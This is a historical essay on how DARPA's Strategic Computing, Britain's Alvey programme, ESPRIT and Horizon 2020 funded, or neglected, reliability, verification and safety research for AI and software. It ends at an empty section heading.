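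The ban made sense for testing computer vision, but an independent check on the camera was worth keeping in a vehicle that had to be dependable, even if stopping would have been safer than driving on stored data. In the demonstration, Martin Marietta got credit for better vision but not for a vehicle that could detect when its vision had failed.

The road-following software was fragile. Its performance changed with the light, sometimes from one test to the next. In autumn, low sun glittering on polished pebbles in the tarmac caused errors. Shadows, repair patches and dirt tracked onto the road by heavy vehicles also caused problems. Another team working on the same problem, at Carnegie Mellon University, marked the edges of a park road with masking tape because its cameras could hardly distinguish the grey asphalt. The team's robot sometimes misidentified a tree trunk as a road.

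No single road-following method worked everywhere. The University of Maryland's first program sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. The second assumed that the ground was flat, and the third could handle hills but not curves. A fourth handled curves on hilly roads but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. In 1991 the Carnegie Mellon team still believed that no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

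Before the June 1986 demonstration, Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests in two months, including 60 runs over the whole track. But these were tests for a known course, and repeating them could make the vehicle reliable there without making it much more robust elsewhere. An observer from the consultancy BDM worried that the company was cutting corners by using the flat-ground program. Another contractor could not test its obstacle-avoidance software in a car park because the software worked only on roads.

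The demonstrations also crowded out riskier research. DARPA had intended the vehicle as a shared test bed for university vision researchers, but Martin Marietta seldom had time to run their experiments. The emphasis on speed discouraged work better done with a slow vehicle. Chuck Thorpe, who led the road-following work at Carnegie Mellon, feared that engineering and demonstrations would displace the programme's scientific goals.

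Commercial interests also affected the design more directly. Advanced Decision Systems, which was writing planning software, wanted the planner to control most of the vehicle's higher functions, which would have enlarged the firm's part in the project and its future market. Carnegie Mellon argued for sharing control among separate modules, and Martin Marietta eventually chose a more balanced arrangement. Roland and Shiman thought the disagreement was a healthy technical debate. They do not describe any contractor opposing safety work, or DARPA asking Martin Marietta for a safety case.

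By November 1987 the programme's autonomous vehicle could average 14 kilometres an hour on its test road and steer around plastic dustbins at up to 8. That summer it had also crossed open country on a route it had planned itself. These were impressive advances in three years. A review panel visited the day after a demonstration, and one of its members, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the project in April 1988. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the army, its intended user, had shown little interest.

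The navy's command-centre project worked much more closely with its users. Developers set up a test bed near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the headquarters received, but isolated it so that its mistakes could not affect real operations. Experienced naval officers validated the software by using it and telling the developers what to change. Roland and Shiman judged the project the most successful of the original applications. Its success shows that the programme could produce useful software, although peacetime work at a headquarters was an easier test than a surprise attack would have been.

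### Could anyone trust these systems in a war?

The best-known critics of military AI belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which began in 1981 as an electronic discussion group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. They objected on moral grounds, fearing that DARPA's unarmed reconnaissance vehicle would turn into a robot tank and asking what computer would notice a child in its path. They also objected that nobody could know whether such systems would work, an argument they made against both Strategic Computing and the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's proposed defence against nuclear missiles.

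Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published a critical assessment of Strategic Computing in 1984. In 1985 David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned from an advisory panel on missile-defence computing and explained why in a series of essays. Jon Jacky wrote about the same problem in *The Atlantic* that year, and wrote a chapter on Strategic Computing in 1987. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a later note on these writings, Jacky still accused the programme's academic supporters of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections".

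Their case about reliability can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. In a war, the system will meet situations that its designers did not foresee.
2. Engineers cannot specify the right response to a situation they have not foreseen, so a proof that the program meets its specification does not cover it.
3. Nobody can test the system realistically, because an exercise cannot reproduce everything a determined enemy might do.
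4. Most software becomes dependable only after people have used it, found its faults and repaired them. A missile defence might get no such trial before the attack.

The conclusion is that nobody would have good reason to trust the system, even if it happened to work.

DARPA's own story about the radar supports the first premise and helps to explain the fourth. The radar's owners had several days to repair it, whereas the operators of a defence against nuclear missiles would have minutes.

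The difficulty with testing is easier to see in a standard model of software reliability, which Rushby described in his 1988 study of AI software for NASA. Suppose a program will fail ν times before all its faults are gone, and that it starts with λ₀ failures an hour. If programmers repair faults as they appear, the failure rate after t hours is

λ(t) = λ₀e^(−λ₀t/ν).

In Rushby's example, ν is 100 and λ₀ is 10. After 10 hours, the program has failed 63 times and the rate has dropped to 3.68 failures an hour. After another 90 hours, the rate is 0.000454 failures an hour, or one in about 2,200 hours, so 100 hours of testing appears to have made a very unreliable program fairly reliable.

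The calculation assumes that the tests present the same mix of situations as real use. In Rushby's example, the same text editor has a 97 per cent chance of running for eight hours without failure when a secretary uses it, but only 83 per cent when a hacker does. If a fault appears only when four aircraft split up, and no tester tries that, the tests will neither find the fault nor include it in the estimated failure rate, even though an enemy can make that situation happen every time.

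DARPA's main answer, among several, was adaptability, since people could change a system's rules without waiting for engineers at home. That helps once somebody has recognised a problem, but it does not answer the objection that the first failure may be the one that matters. The claim that a machine would adapt correctly by itself also concerns unforeseen situations, and needs its own evidence.

Much of the programme aimed to build systems that would advise people. The Pilot's Associate would take over routine tasks so that the pilot could think about tactics. The naval system would suggest several courses of action and explain them, and the commander would choose. Because a person can catch a bad suggestion, such a system could be useful even if it was sometimes wrong. This protection depends on time and information. A pilot with two seconds to decide may have to accept or ignore a suggestion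 that a commander with an hour could question.

The critics' argument also seems to count against soldiers, whom armies trust to some extent in situations that nobody has specified or rehearsed. The relevant comparison may therefore be with a tired human operator. This objection has some merit, but people bring common sense to new situations, and different people tend to make different mistakes. A thousand copies of one program may all make the same mistake at once, as every radar of that type presumably would have done.

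A reconnaissance vehicle that stops at a shadow loses time, but a false alarm in a missile defence system could start a war. DARPA called missile defence an extreme case, in which people would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems. When two senators pressed Cooper, DARPA's director, in a hearing about how long anyone would have to decide whether to fire, he dismissed the question as hypothetical. Yet Roland and Shiman report that he privately doubted missile defence would work and moved as much of that research as he could out of DARPA, which suggests he was closer to the agency's critics on this application than he appeared in public.

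A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed DARPA's applications in December 1984, but two members dissented in part. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for a major IBM computer system, thought the plan favoured the glamorous over the "doable". Robert Everett, who had worked on the computers for US air defence, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than computing power. Neither tried to stop the programme, and the panel placed their objections deep in a generally favourable report.

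The critics were most persuasive about autonomous weapons that had to work the first time. Their case was weaker against an advisory system that people could test for months and overrule, as the navy did at Pearl Harbor. Their campaign does not seem to have redirected the budget towards verification, and Roland and Shiman found that the opposition improved the programme's standing in the Pentagon.

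### Formal proof for secure computers

The US military did fund formal verification, but for computer security. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, traced this interest to the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, which held several users' programs and data in memory at once, so a user without clearance might read another's secrets. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency, which protects classified US communications, told a conference that designers must treat users' programs as hostile.

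Ordinary testing was inadequate for systems that spies might attack. A test with typical users shows how often a system fails by accident, but a spy will search for the one input that gets past its controls. In trials, teams of friendly attackers had got past the security controls of every system they tried. In 1972 an air force panel under James Anderson, a computer consultant, estimated that the lack of a secure shared system was costing the air force $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research programme. Strategic Computing had no comparable estimate of what unreliable AI would cost.

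Security also had a rule that engineers could write down. Each file has a classification from unclassified (0) to top secret (3), and each user has a clearance on the same scale. A user with clearance C may read a file with classification F only if C ≥ F. But a program running for a user with secret clearance could still copy a secret file into an unclassified one, so the standard mathematical model, Bell–LaPadula, also restricts writing to a lower level.

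Major Roger Schell, the air force officer who had commissioned the panel's study, wanted to put such checks into a security kernel, a small part of the operating system that must approve every attempt to reach data. The panel adopted this idea in its report. Engineers could then try to prove that the computer starts in a state that obeys the rules, and that no operation the kernel allows can lead from such a state to one that breaks them. If both are true, the rules hold however long the computer runs and whatever programs its users write, which is more cases than testing could cover.

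Even here, the proof depended on the model. Some trusted programs had to be allowed to break the ordinary rules. Information could also leak through covert channels; one program could, for example, signal to another by slowing the machine down. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that designers could not in practice remove all such channels.

The Defense Department finalized its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, in 1983, the year of the Strategic Computing plan. The top class, A1, required formal verification of the design. As a side effect of this work, the government came to treat some theorem-proving programs as auxiliary military equipment for export purposes. The market for secure computers undermined the effort to build systems with the highest assurance.

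The Pentagon had already funded formal proofs when it started Strategic Computing. It could not simply apply the same method to a vehicle that had to recognise a road, because nobody could define a road as exactly as a security clearance, but it could have applied the method to simpler rules about what the vehicle must never do.

### Two standards for one AI program

Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, offered a way to separate these problems. He accepted Parnas's complaint that rules taken from human experts tend to be "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate", and thought that in many settings people should not use such software without compelling evidence that they could trust it. He divided the requirements for an AI program's competence into desired competency, which is how well the program should perform, and minimum competency, which is the level below which its performance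 must not fall.

For a pilot's adviser, the desired standard might be to suggest tactics as good as an experienced pilot's, which evaluators could test by comparing its suggestions with those of real pilots. Rushby asked whose answers should serve as the standard, whether judges should know which answers came from the machine, and how to set realistic time limits. He also considered comparing AI programs with simple linear models, which are weighted sums of a few measurements. An AI program that does no better than such a model adds little.

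The minimum standard might be that the adviser never recommends a course that would fly the aircraft into a hillside on its map. An engineer can specify this without defining good tactics, and might then be able to prove that a small checking program blocks every such recommendation, however the tactical rules produced it. The pilot would still depend on an accurate map and a correct position, and the adviser could still give poor tactical advice.

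Rushby also examined ways to check the rules without running them. For example, a system advising a pilot might have one rule for turning back when fuel is low and another for pursuing any enemy within range. These conflict when fuel is low and an enemy is near. A system with 6,500 rules has about 21 million pairs to compare, which is too many for a person but manageable for a computer. Such a check can find conflicts and some gaps, but it cannot detect where the experts were wrong about the world.

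Rushby's proposals gave DARPA's critics part of what they had asked for by identifying claims that engineers could test or prove even when nobody could specify the whole task. But the proposals appeared in October 1988, six months after DARPA had cancelled the land vehicle, and NASA had paid for them. They were still weakest on measuring reliability. Rushby gave eleven pages to the reliability of conventional software and no more than two to that of AI systems.

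## Britain's Alvey programme and European software research, 1983 to 1995

In April 1983, ministers announced the Alvey programme, a five-year British research programme in advanced computing. It was named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who chaired the committee that proposed it. Like Strategic Computing, it was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, but it had a separate software engineering field with its own director and budget. This field included the programme's work on verification and reliability. Most of the AI research was in another field, "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS), which included expert systems. The remaining two fields were microchips and "man-machine interfaces", the latter of which included speech recognition and some computer vision.

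### Why ministers refused to pay 90 per cent

The committee estimated that the research would cost £350 million, with about £50 million of it in universities and £300 million in industry. The government would pay for all the university work. For industry, the committee recommended public funding of 50 per cent for most projects and 90 per cent where companies had to share the results widely.

Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, rejected the higher rate of 90 per cent, arguing that it "does not secure a sufficient industrial commitment" and could separate the programme from industry's needs (Hansard, 1983). The government would instead fund 50 per cent of all industrial work, which brought its total contribution to £200 million (half of £300 million, plus £50 million).

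*Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a thesis based on 61 interviews, traces how the government's proposed share of the costs fell. An early workshop asked the government to pay for everything. Officials later hoped for an average of about 60 per cent, and one of them recalled Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, answering "fifty or nothing". An average of 60 per cent implies that about a quarter of the industrial work, or £75 million, would have received the 90 per cent rate.

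A company pays half of a project's cost when the subsidy is 50 per cent and a tenth when it is 90 per cent, so it has to expect five times as much private gain to join at the lower rate. Alvey's rules also obliged companies to share results with their partners and license them to others on reasonable terms, which reduced the gain a company could expect to keep. The committee had meant the 90 per cent rate for projects where this mattered most. A flat 50 per cent was therefore hardest on work such as collecting failure data for the whole industry, since most of the benefit goes to other firms. Viscount Hanworth similarly warned in the House of Lords that nobody might take on some vital work without a larger subsidy.

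Lord Trefgarne, speaking for the government, reasonably worried that companies paying only 10 per cent of the cost might do research for its own sake. A company may refuse to pay half because the benefits would go to its rivals, or because the project is of little use to anyone. A government that pays the same share of every project's cost cannot distinguish between these cases.

The 50 per cent rule also did not ensure that public money paid for new research. A software executive told Keliher that the company had joined to do research it wanted to do anyway. *The Alvey Programme* (Ostler, 1990), a review of a memoir by the programme's director, Brian Oakley, and the journalist Kenneth Owen, quoted a remark by Bill Fawcett, who ran the microchip field. Fawcett reasoned that if Alvey was paying the electronics companies GEC and Plessey for things they would not otherwise do, either Alvey or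 the companies had got something wrong. It is hard to see, though, why the companies needed a grant for work they would have done anyway.

### Less for software, more for chips and AI

Keliher's figures show how far the programme moved from the committee's proposal.

| Field (millions of pounds) | Committee's proposal | Total to June 1987 | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microchips and chip design | 115 | 132 | 74 |
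| Software engineering | 70 | 54 | 33 |
| Large demonstrators | 58 | 43 | 26 |
| Man-machine interfaces | 44 | 48 | 32 |
| IKBS | 26 | 51 | 33 |
| Networks and infrastructure | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Education | 20 | – | – |
| Total | 352 | 333 | 202 |

The government's total matches its whole five-year budget, so these figures probably include money the programme had promised but not yet paid. The totals also assume that companies matched their grants exactly, which Keliher could not check. According to Hansard (1985), the minister Geoffrey Pattie expected in October 1985 to spend rather more on software engineering, about £40 million of government money on some 85 projects.

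Software engineering fell from 20 per cent of the proposed budget to 16 per cent of the actual total, while the money for IKBS almost doubled. A lack of grants does not seem to have been the cause, since someone at a major software house told Keliher that funds had never been a problem. Only 34 companies took part in the field's collaborative projects, although Britain had about 15,000 software firms. Few of these firms had any tradition of research, and paying half the cost of a project was a sacrifice because engineers working on it were not earning fees from customers. The 50 per cent funding rate was not the only obstacle, because the field's strategy was also narrow and its managers rejected proposals on databases.

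The largest companies had more say. GEC, Plessey and the computer maker ICL supplied seven of the fourteen members of the working group that helped the committee write its plan. Chips received more than a third of the government's money, although one civil servant considered software engineering the most important part of the programme and thought the big companies would have done the chip work without Alvey.

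Several of Keliher's interviewees also complained that the software strategy suited defence and telecommunications companies better than banks or retailers. Pattie told Parliament that no Alvey software project was specifically for defence. Both claims could be true, because tools for large, long-lived systems can suit a defence contractor without being designed specifically for defence. This bias may have helped reliability research. One academic told Keliher that commercial software has to be adaptable above all, whereas military software has to be safe and secure.

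Neither Keliher nor Pattie gave a separate total for formal methods or reliability, but the size of some grants is known. *Software Reliability Modelling Study* (2004), by the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London, records that the centre received £24,000 for a three-year study that began in February 1985. The centre's *Software Reliability Modelling* records another £750,000 for a larger project from 1986 to 1990, with partners including GEC, British Aerospace, ICL and the software company Logica. Together the two grants equal 1.9 per cent of Pattie's £40 million. The true share for reliability and formal methods was higher, because this figure leaves out the partners' money and all the work on proof.

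The biggest software project, IPSE 2.5, shows why a better estimate is hard to make. It cost £5.5 million, about a tenth of the field's money, and was meant to build a set of tools for managing software development from start to finish. Mural, a program that helps engineers construct and check proofs, was the only part that was formal methods in a strict sense.

IPSE 2.5 also nearly failed for commercial reasons. Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, recalled that Cliff Jones, then at Manchester University, had recruited three industrial partners before learning that they were merging. No single board would defend everything the three had promised, and ICL had to get a revised plan approved at the last minute.

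### How a reliability growth model works

The £24,000 study was about reliability growth models, which use the failures seen so far in testing to predict how often a program will fail as programmers repair its faults. Rushby's exponential model is one of them. The City University study used failure counts, for which testers record only the number of failures in each period.

Suppose a team tests a program for 100 hours a week and sees 24 failures in the first week and 12 in the second. In model A, the number of failures halves every week, while in model B it is 24 divided by the week number.

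| Week | Failures observed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | not yet known | 0.05 | 2.4 |

After two weeks, both models fit the data perfectly, but for week 10, model A predicts one failure in about 2,100 hours and model B predicts one in 42 hours. A manager who trusted model A might release the program far too early.

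The City University researchers considered this a serious problem with the existing models, because nobody could know in advance which one would suit a particular program. They developed ways to compare each model's earlier predictions with what happened next. In the example, model A predicted nine failures in weeks 3 and 4 together, and the testers saw 14. If failures occur at random and model A is right, there is about a 7 per cent chance of seeing 14 or more, so the team has some reason to prefer model B but should keep checking.

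The centre concluded that engineers could now generally obtain reliability predictions and know that they were accurate. This depends on tests that resemble real use, and it cannot apply to extremely low failure rates. The strictest level of IEC 61508, an international safety standard that Jones and Thomas discuss, allows a continuously operating safety function no more than one failure in 100 million hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would have to run the system without a failure for about 34,000 years, or a thousand copies for 34 years. For systems like these, engineers need other evidence, such as proof.

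### Did any of this reach the AI projects?

ICL had 12 projects in software engineering and 10 in IKBS, and GEC had 6 and 8 respectively, so their engineers could have carried methods from one field to the other. Jones and Thomas describe a line of formal-methods work that came into Alvey from an earlier university programme on distributed computing, through Rob Witty, the deputy head of software engineering. They mention no similar route into IKBS.

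The programme's structure did not help, because Oakley appointed a separate director for each field and each director then drew up a strategy. The long-term goal of the software strategy was an "information system factory", which would use techniques from IKBS to help people produce software, rather than apply software engineering methods to AI. The objectives for IKBS were to promote research, develop the results and stimulate prototypes, but they did not cover how to check the systems.

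Some of the AI projects would have been good candidates for checking. One £1.4 million project was to monitor the condition of helicopter gearboxes. Another, a £7 million project, was to put the rules for social security benefits into a computer so that staff could make decisions and the public could find out what they were entitled to. The specification for this system already existed in law, so an engineer could have checked the rules for conflicts or tried to prove that the system would never refuse anyone who met the legal conditions. Keliher describes the planned public terminals and the staff's fears for their jobs but mentions no reliability target or formal check of the rules.

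This evidence is about plans and committees, so individual AI teams may still have done careful verification. But the barriers between fields were high. Ostler, who had helped to run the successor programme, wrote in 1990 that it was still impossible to devise a project combining speech and natural language that satisfied the separate committees for each. Cooperation between AI researchers and specialists in software proof was probably no easier.

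The division also affects estimates of Alvey's spending on safety. The City University grants equal about 0.4 per cent of the government's total spending on the programme. Someone who counted only IKBS as AI would leave them out and might put Alvey's safety share at zero, even though the programme was funding reliability research in a neighbouring field.

### ESPRIT and the move towards safety

Much of this research continued with European money. ESPRIT, the European Community's information technology programme, was already running a pilot when ministers approved Alvey. Keliher put ESPRIT's cost at £900 million over five years. Two early ESPRIT projects, TRUST and REQUEST, used the results of City University's small study, as did SCOPE later.

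SCOPE (1989–94) was a project on certifying software products. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, its purpose was to help customers choose products and to clarify the legal position of suppliers. The Centre for Software Reliability's *SCOPE* records that the project was worth 16 million ecus (the European currency unit before the euro), of which 614,000 went to City University. Certification could also increase what a company gained from making its software reliable, because customers could see which of two products was more dependable.

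Predictably Dependable Computing Systems (PDCS) was a more basic research project. Its first phase ran from 1989 to 1991 and its second from August 1992 to October 1995. The Centre for Software Reliability's *PDCS* lists universities and laboratories in Britain, France, Italy, Austria and Sweden as participants in the first phase, and no industrial partners. The researchers wanted to measure and predict the dependability of whole systems, both hardware and software, early enough to influence their design. The second phase concentrated on systems that had to be safe or secure.

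PDCS produced MEFISTO, a simulator for fault injection, in which engineers cause a fault on purpose to see whether the system can handle it. For example, they might change one digit of the altitude stored in a simulated flight computer and check that the backup detects the error. CORDIS's *Predictably Dependable Computing Systems* presents MEFISTO as a way to test fault-tolerant systems early in their design. Fault injection tests robustness only against the faults that engineers think to try.

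Britain also had a programme in the 1990s on safety-critical systems, whose failure could injure or kill people. The Centre for Software Reliability's *Research Projects* shows that City University was also turning to safety-critical systems. SHIP (1993–95) dealt with the safety of hazardous industrial processes when their design contains faults. DATUM (1993–96) tried to combine different kinds of measurable evidence about a safety-critical system. None of these project names refers to AI or expert systems.

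### What industry adopted

In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley, Alvey's former director, credited the programme with better collaboration between companies and universities, a pool of skilled people and some new techniques, but admitted that few commercially successful products had followed. The government had also halved its yearly support, according to Ostler, from £200 million over five years for Alvey to less than £60 million over three for its successor.

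Mural found a user outside the universities, the atomic energy establishment at Winfrith, but the best-documented industrial uses of formal methods in Britain came mostly from elsewhere. Cliff Jones, who helped develop the VDM specification method, and Martyn Thomas, a founder of the software company Praxis, know these cases at first hand. Both believe strongly in formal methods, so their accounts of failure are more convincing than their praise.

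The protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor is the most expensive example. Its American supplier, Westinghouse, had written about 100,000 lines of code without a formal specification, and the British regulator then required formal verification. From 1989 to 1993, a team that grew to more than 80 people translated the written specifications into mathematics and compared the code with them. They used MALPAS, an analysis tool that grew out of pre-Alvey research at a military laboratory. The work cost £7 million, nine times City University's two Alvey grants. Much of that went on the translation, which the developers could have avoided by writing a formal specification at the start.

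While bidding for an information system for London's air traffic controllers, Praxis wrote a formal specification and found more than 100 points that it had to ask the customer to clarify. It was then confident enough to promise to repair any major fault for free for five years. The system failed so rarely that the controllers' organisation later asked Praxis to retrain staff to restart it. Two academics who studied the project's records concluded, with many reservations, that formal methods can contribute to very reliable code.

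IBM worked with Oxford University from the early 1980s to specify parts of CICS, its software for processing business transactions, in the formal notation Z. The partners reported finding more errors early and fewer overall, and won a Queen's Award in 1992. But when some of the researchers met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at the IBM laboratory. Its supporters had moved to other jobs, and managers less sympathetic to Z had chosen the methods for later versions of CICS.

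Researchers at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, which had helped to build Mural, wrote in ERCIM News (1998) that companies thought formal methods were too academic, difficult and expensive, and wanted better tools. Nobody developed those tools, they said, because so few companies used the methods. Bowen (2025), a specialist in the field, wrote that formal methods were still little used in practice except for safety and security.

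In safety and security work, a customer or regulator can insist on evidence. In 1991 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued an interim standard that required formal specification and verification of safety-critical software, although several defence companies had tried to get it withdrawn. A full version in 1997 kept the requirement, but a later edition recommended civil standards instead. One of these was IEC 61508, which recommends formal methods at its strictest level but doesn't require them. Jones and Thomas report that major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to go further. Thomas also remembered a meeting at the air traffic organisation about a later system. Praxis's successor was offering formal proofs as part of the safety evidence, and someone objected that once the regulator had seen evidence that strong, it might always ask for it.

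## Horizon 2020 and the call for trustworthy AI, 2014 to 2020

Horizon 2020 succeeded the European programmes that had funded ESPRIT and PDCS. The European Commission spread its AI money across calls for robotics, software, health and other subjects rather than setting a single AI budget. At first it asked for dependable machines mainly in its robotics calls. It added "trustworthy AI" to its information and communication technology (ICT) programme in July 2019, when only the 2020 calls had yet to open. The new phrase made safety more visible, but safety research probably received only about 5 to 7 per cent of the money in the main AI and robotics calls for 2020. This is an estimate, and the true share could be several times lower or higher.

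### Dependability in the robotics calls

The first robotics call closed in April 2014 and attracted 154 proposals. According to Ideal-ist's *Robotics*, a copy of the call kept by a network of national funding advisers, the Commission wanted to improve ten abilities of industrial and service robots, including dependability, perception, motion and adaptability. It also wanted robots to interact safely with people and supported benchmarks that might lead to certification.

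The European Commission's call neither defined dependability nor set a maximum failure rate. Its numerical targets were commercial, such as a third of the market for industrial robots by 2020. The Commission based the call on a research agenda from euRobotics, its partner in a planned public-private partnership, and gave priority to projects that met industrial or market needs.

The European Commission's robotics unit put its funding under the 2014–2015 ICT programme at almost €160 million. An equal split among the ten abilities would have given dependability about €16 million, but the call did not require one.

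In 2017 Ideal-ist again listed dependability among the abilities the Commission wanted, and safety certification became a separate topic. COVR, a project funded under that call, wrote test procedures for robots that share a workspace with people. A factory can use them, for example, to measure how hard a robot arm would hit someone. Robot makers have a commercial reason to run the tests because they can show customers the results.

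In the 2018 call on AI, by contrast, the European Commission offered €20 million for an online platform where companies could find algorithms, tools and expert help (*Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020 5.i. Information and Communication Technologies*, 2019). The Commission mentioned ethics as one aspect of a research agenda that the winners would write, but it did not ask for reliability, robustness or verification.

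The European Commission made much stronger demands in a 2019 call on networks of computers that control physical systems, such as factories and transport. The call offered €38 million for methods that could guarantee overall reliability even when some components were unreliable and unforeseen conditions arose. The Commission's *Horizon 2020* (2018), an earlier version of the same programme, listed this call under the heading "Technologies for Digitising European Industry". That heading also covered photonics and wearable electronics. A year later the Commission added "Artificial Intelligence and" to the front of it, so measuring AI funding by heading would have shown a jump.

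### What the expert group meant by robustness

The Commission appointed an expert group on AI in June 2018. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the group's two tasks as writing ethics guidelines and recommending policies and investments. The 52 members published the guidelines on 8 April 2019. They wrote that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it. One was technical robustness and safety, and the others included privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability.

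The robustness requirement had four parts, which a system that looks for tumours in X-rays can illustrate:

- **Resilience to attack.** The hospital should protect the system against, for example, someone who tampers with its training images.
- **A fallback plan.** If something goes wrong, the system might pass the image to a radiologist.
- **Accuracy.** The system should make correct judgements and, where errors are unavoidable, indicate how likely they are.
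- **Reliability and reproducibility.** The system should work on a range of images, perhaps from several makes of scanner, and give the same result when someone repeats the test under the same conditions.

The group's "reliability" is close to what engineers call robustness, because it concerns how a system performs across a range of situations. An engineer would also want to know how often the system fails under stated conditions. The experts set no maximum failure rates, which was sensible because an error rate that is tolerable for recommending films would be far too high for detecting tumours. They provided a checklist of questions instead, so a developer could say that it had considered robustness without showing that its system reached any particular level of it.

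The guidelines were voluntary, but Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* described them as remarkably concrete compared with earlier codes, citing, for example, the advice to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before developing it.

### Did industry weaken the guidelines?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, thought that it did. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. The group instead wrote in the final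 version about "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

The group's membership partly supports his account. Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, and only four of the 52 were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta counted lobbying associations together with companies and got 26, half the group. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also thought industry had too much influence. She said that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby group, had made sure the red lines were removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

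Metzinger described the wider practice of companies joining an ethical debate to delay or prevent laws as "ethics washing". In an extract published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he also dismissed trustworthy AI as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, shared his disappointment in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019). Molavi (2019) questioned the group's diversity and argued that effective red lines and law enforcement had to come next.

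Academics as well as industry pushed for deletions. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people or develop consciousness. Metzinger considered these very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them. The academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, and the members reduced it to a footnote. Floridi had recently joined a Google advisory council, which he disclosed, but many researchers without such links also thought these scenarios unrealistic.

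Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, defended the guidelines as "a significant improvement". He was concerned about "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks whichever principles suit what it already does. A clear, shared and public standard makes that harder. Even Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, so he and Floridi disagreed mainly about what was missing from them.

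The evidence that industry got the red lines removed is fairly good, since two members gave similar accounts. But the red lines limited how people could use AI, and none of those Metzinger described concerned how often a system fails. The robustness requirement remained. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an April 2020 article in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, pointed out that even robust and reliable systems could easily serve bad purposes.

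The voluntary status of the guidelines mattered more for robustness research than the missing red lines. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, which therefore did little to increase what companies gained from safety work. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh thought the best idea in the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI was to require checks on some systems before companies could sell them. Such checks would give companies a direct reason to pay for evidence. The ethics debate may have delayed legislation, but the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act requires such checks for high-risk systems and bans some kinds of social scoring.

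### How "trustworthy AI" entered the calls

The Commission revised its ICT programme on 2 July 2019, less than three months after the guidelines came out. It wrote in the introduction that EU-funded projects in AI and robotics would ensure the development of trustworthy products and services, and would have to comply with ethical principles supported by EU institutions. This applied to every such project, but the Commission did not say in the introduction what evidence a project should provide.

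The call most directly linked to the guidelines was on AI for manufacturing, with €47 million for research. Applicants had to follow the expert group's principles and recommend ways to apply them in factories. They also had to consider safety, keep people in control and deal with unforeseen events. Each project was to demonstrate its technology in at least two realistic settings "of significant economic value".

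Elsewhere the changes were smaller. In 2019, the Commission wanted AI to give robots "the ability to interact with people and environments". In an otherwise similar call for 2020, it wanted robots to be able to "safely interact" with them. It also added safety to the issues that projects should address, which already included user needs and ethics. The four robot technologies in the call stayed the same, so an applicant could probably have met the new wording with much the same research.

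A €50 million call for networks of AI research centres offered more room for safety research. The Commission set aside €48 million for up to four networks, at up to €12 million each, and €2 million for a project to coordinate them. The four winners were TAILOR, ELISE, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4Media. Networks could work on one or more of four themes:

- the foundations of AI and methods for trusted AI, including explainability, lack of bias, safety, reliability and verifiability
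- intelligent robots
- perception and interaction with people and surroundings
- AI hardware and AI that runs on local devices

A network could therefore satisfy the call without doing any verification. The Commission also expected industry to help define each network's research priorities and wanted doctoral programmes that focused on industrial problems.

TAILOR, led by Linköping University in Sweden, was the network most clearly focused on trustworthy AI. It aimed to combine machine learning with logical reasoning and optimisation. In a warehouse robot, for example, a neural network might estimate where people are standing, and a planning program might work out a route that stays at least a metre from each of them. As with the automated car's braking rule, engineers could try to prove that the planner always keeps this distance, but the proof would cover only people the neural network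 had detected.

TAILOR's products included a research roadmap and an online handbook of trustworthy AI. These help organise a scattered field and train newcomers, but they do not measure whether any AI system became more robust.

### Why the published totals differ

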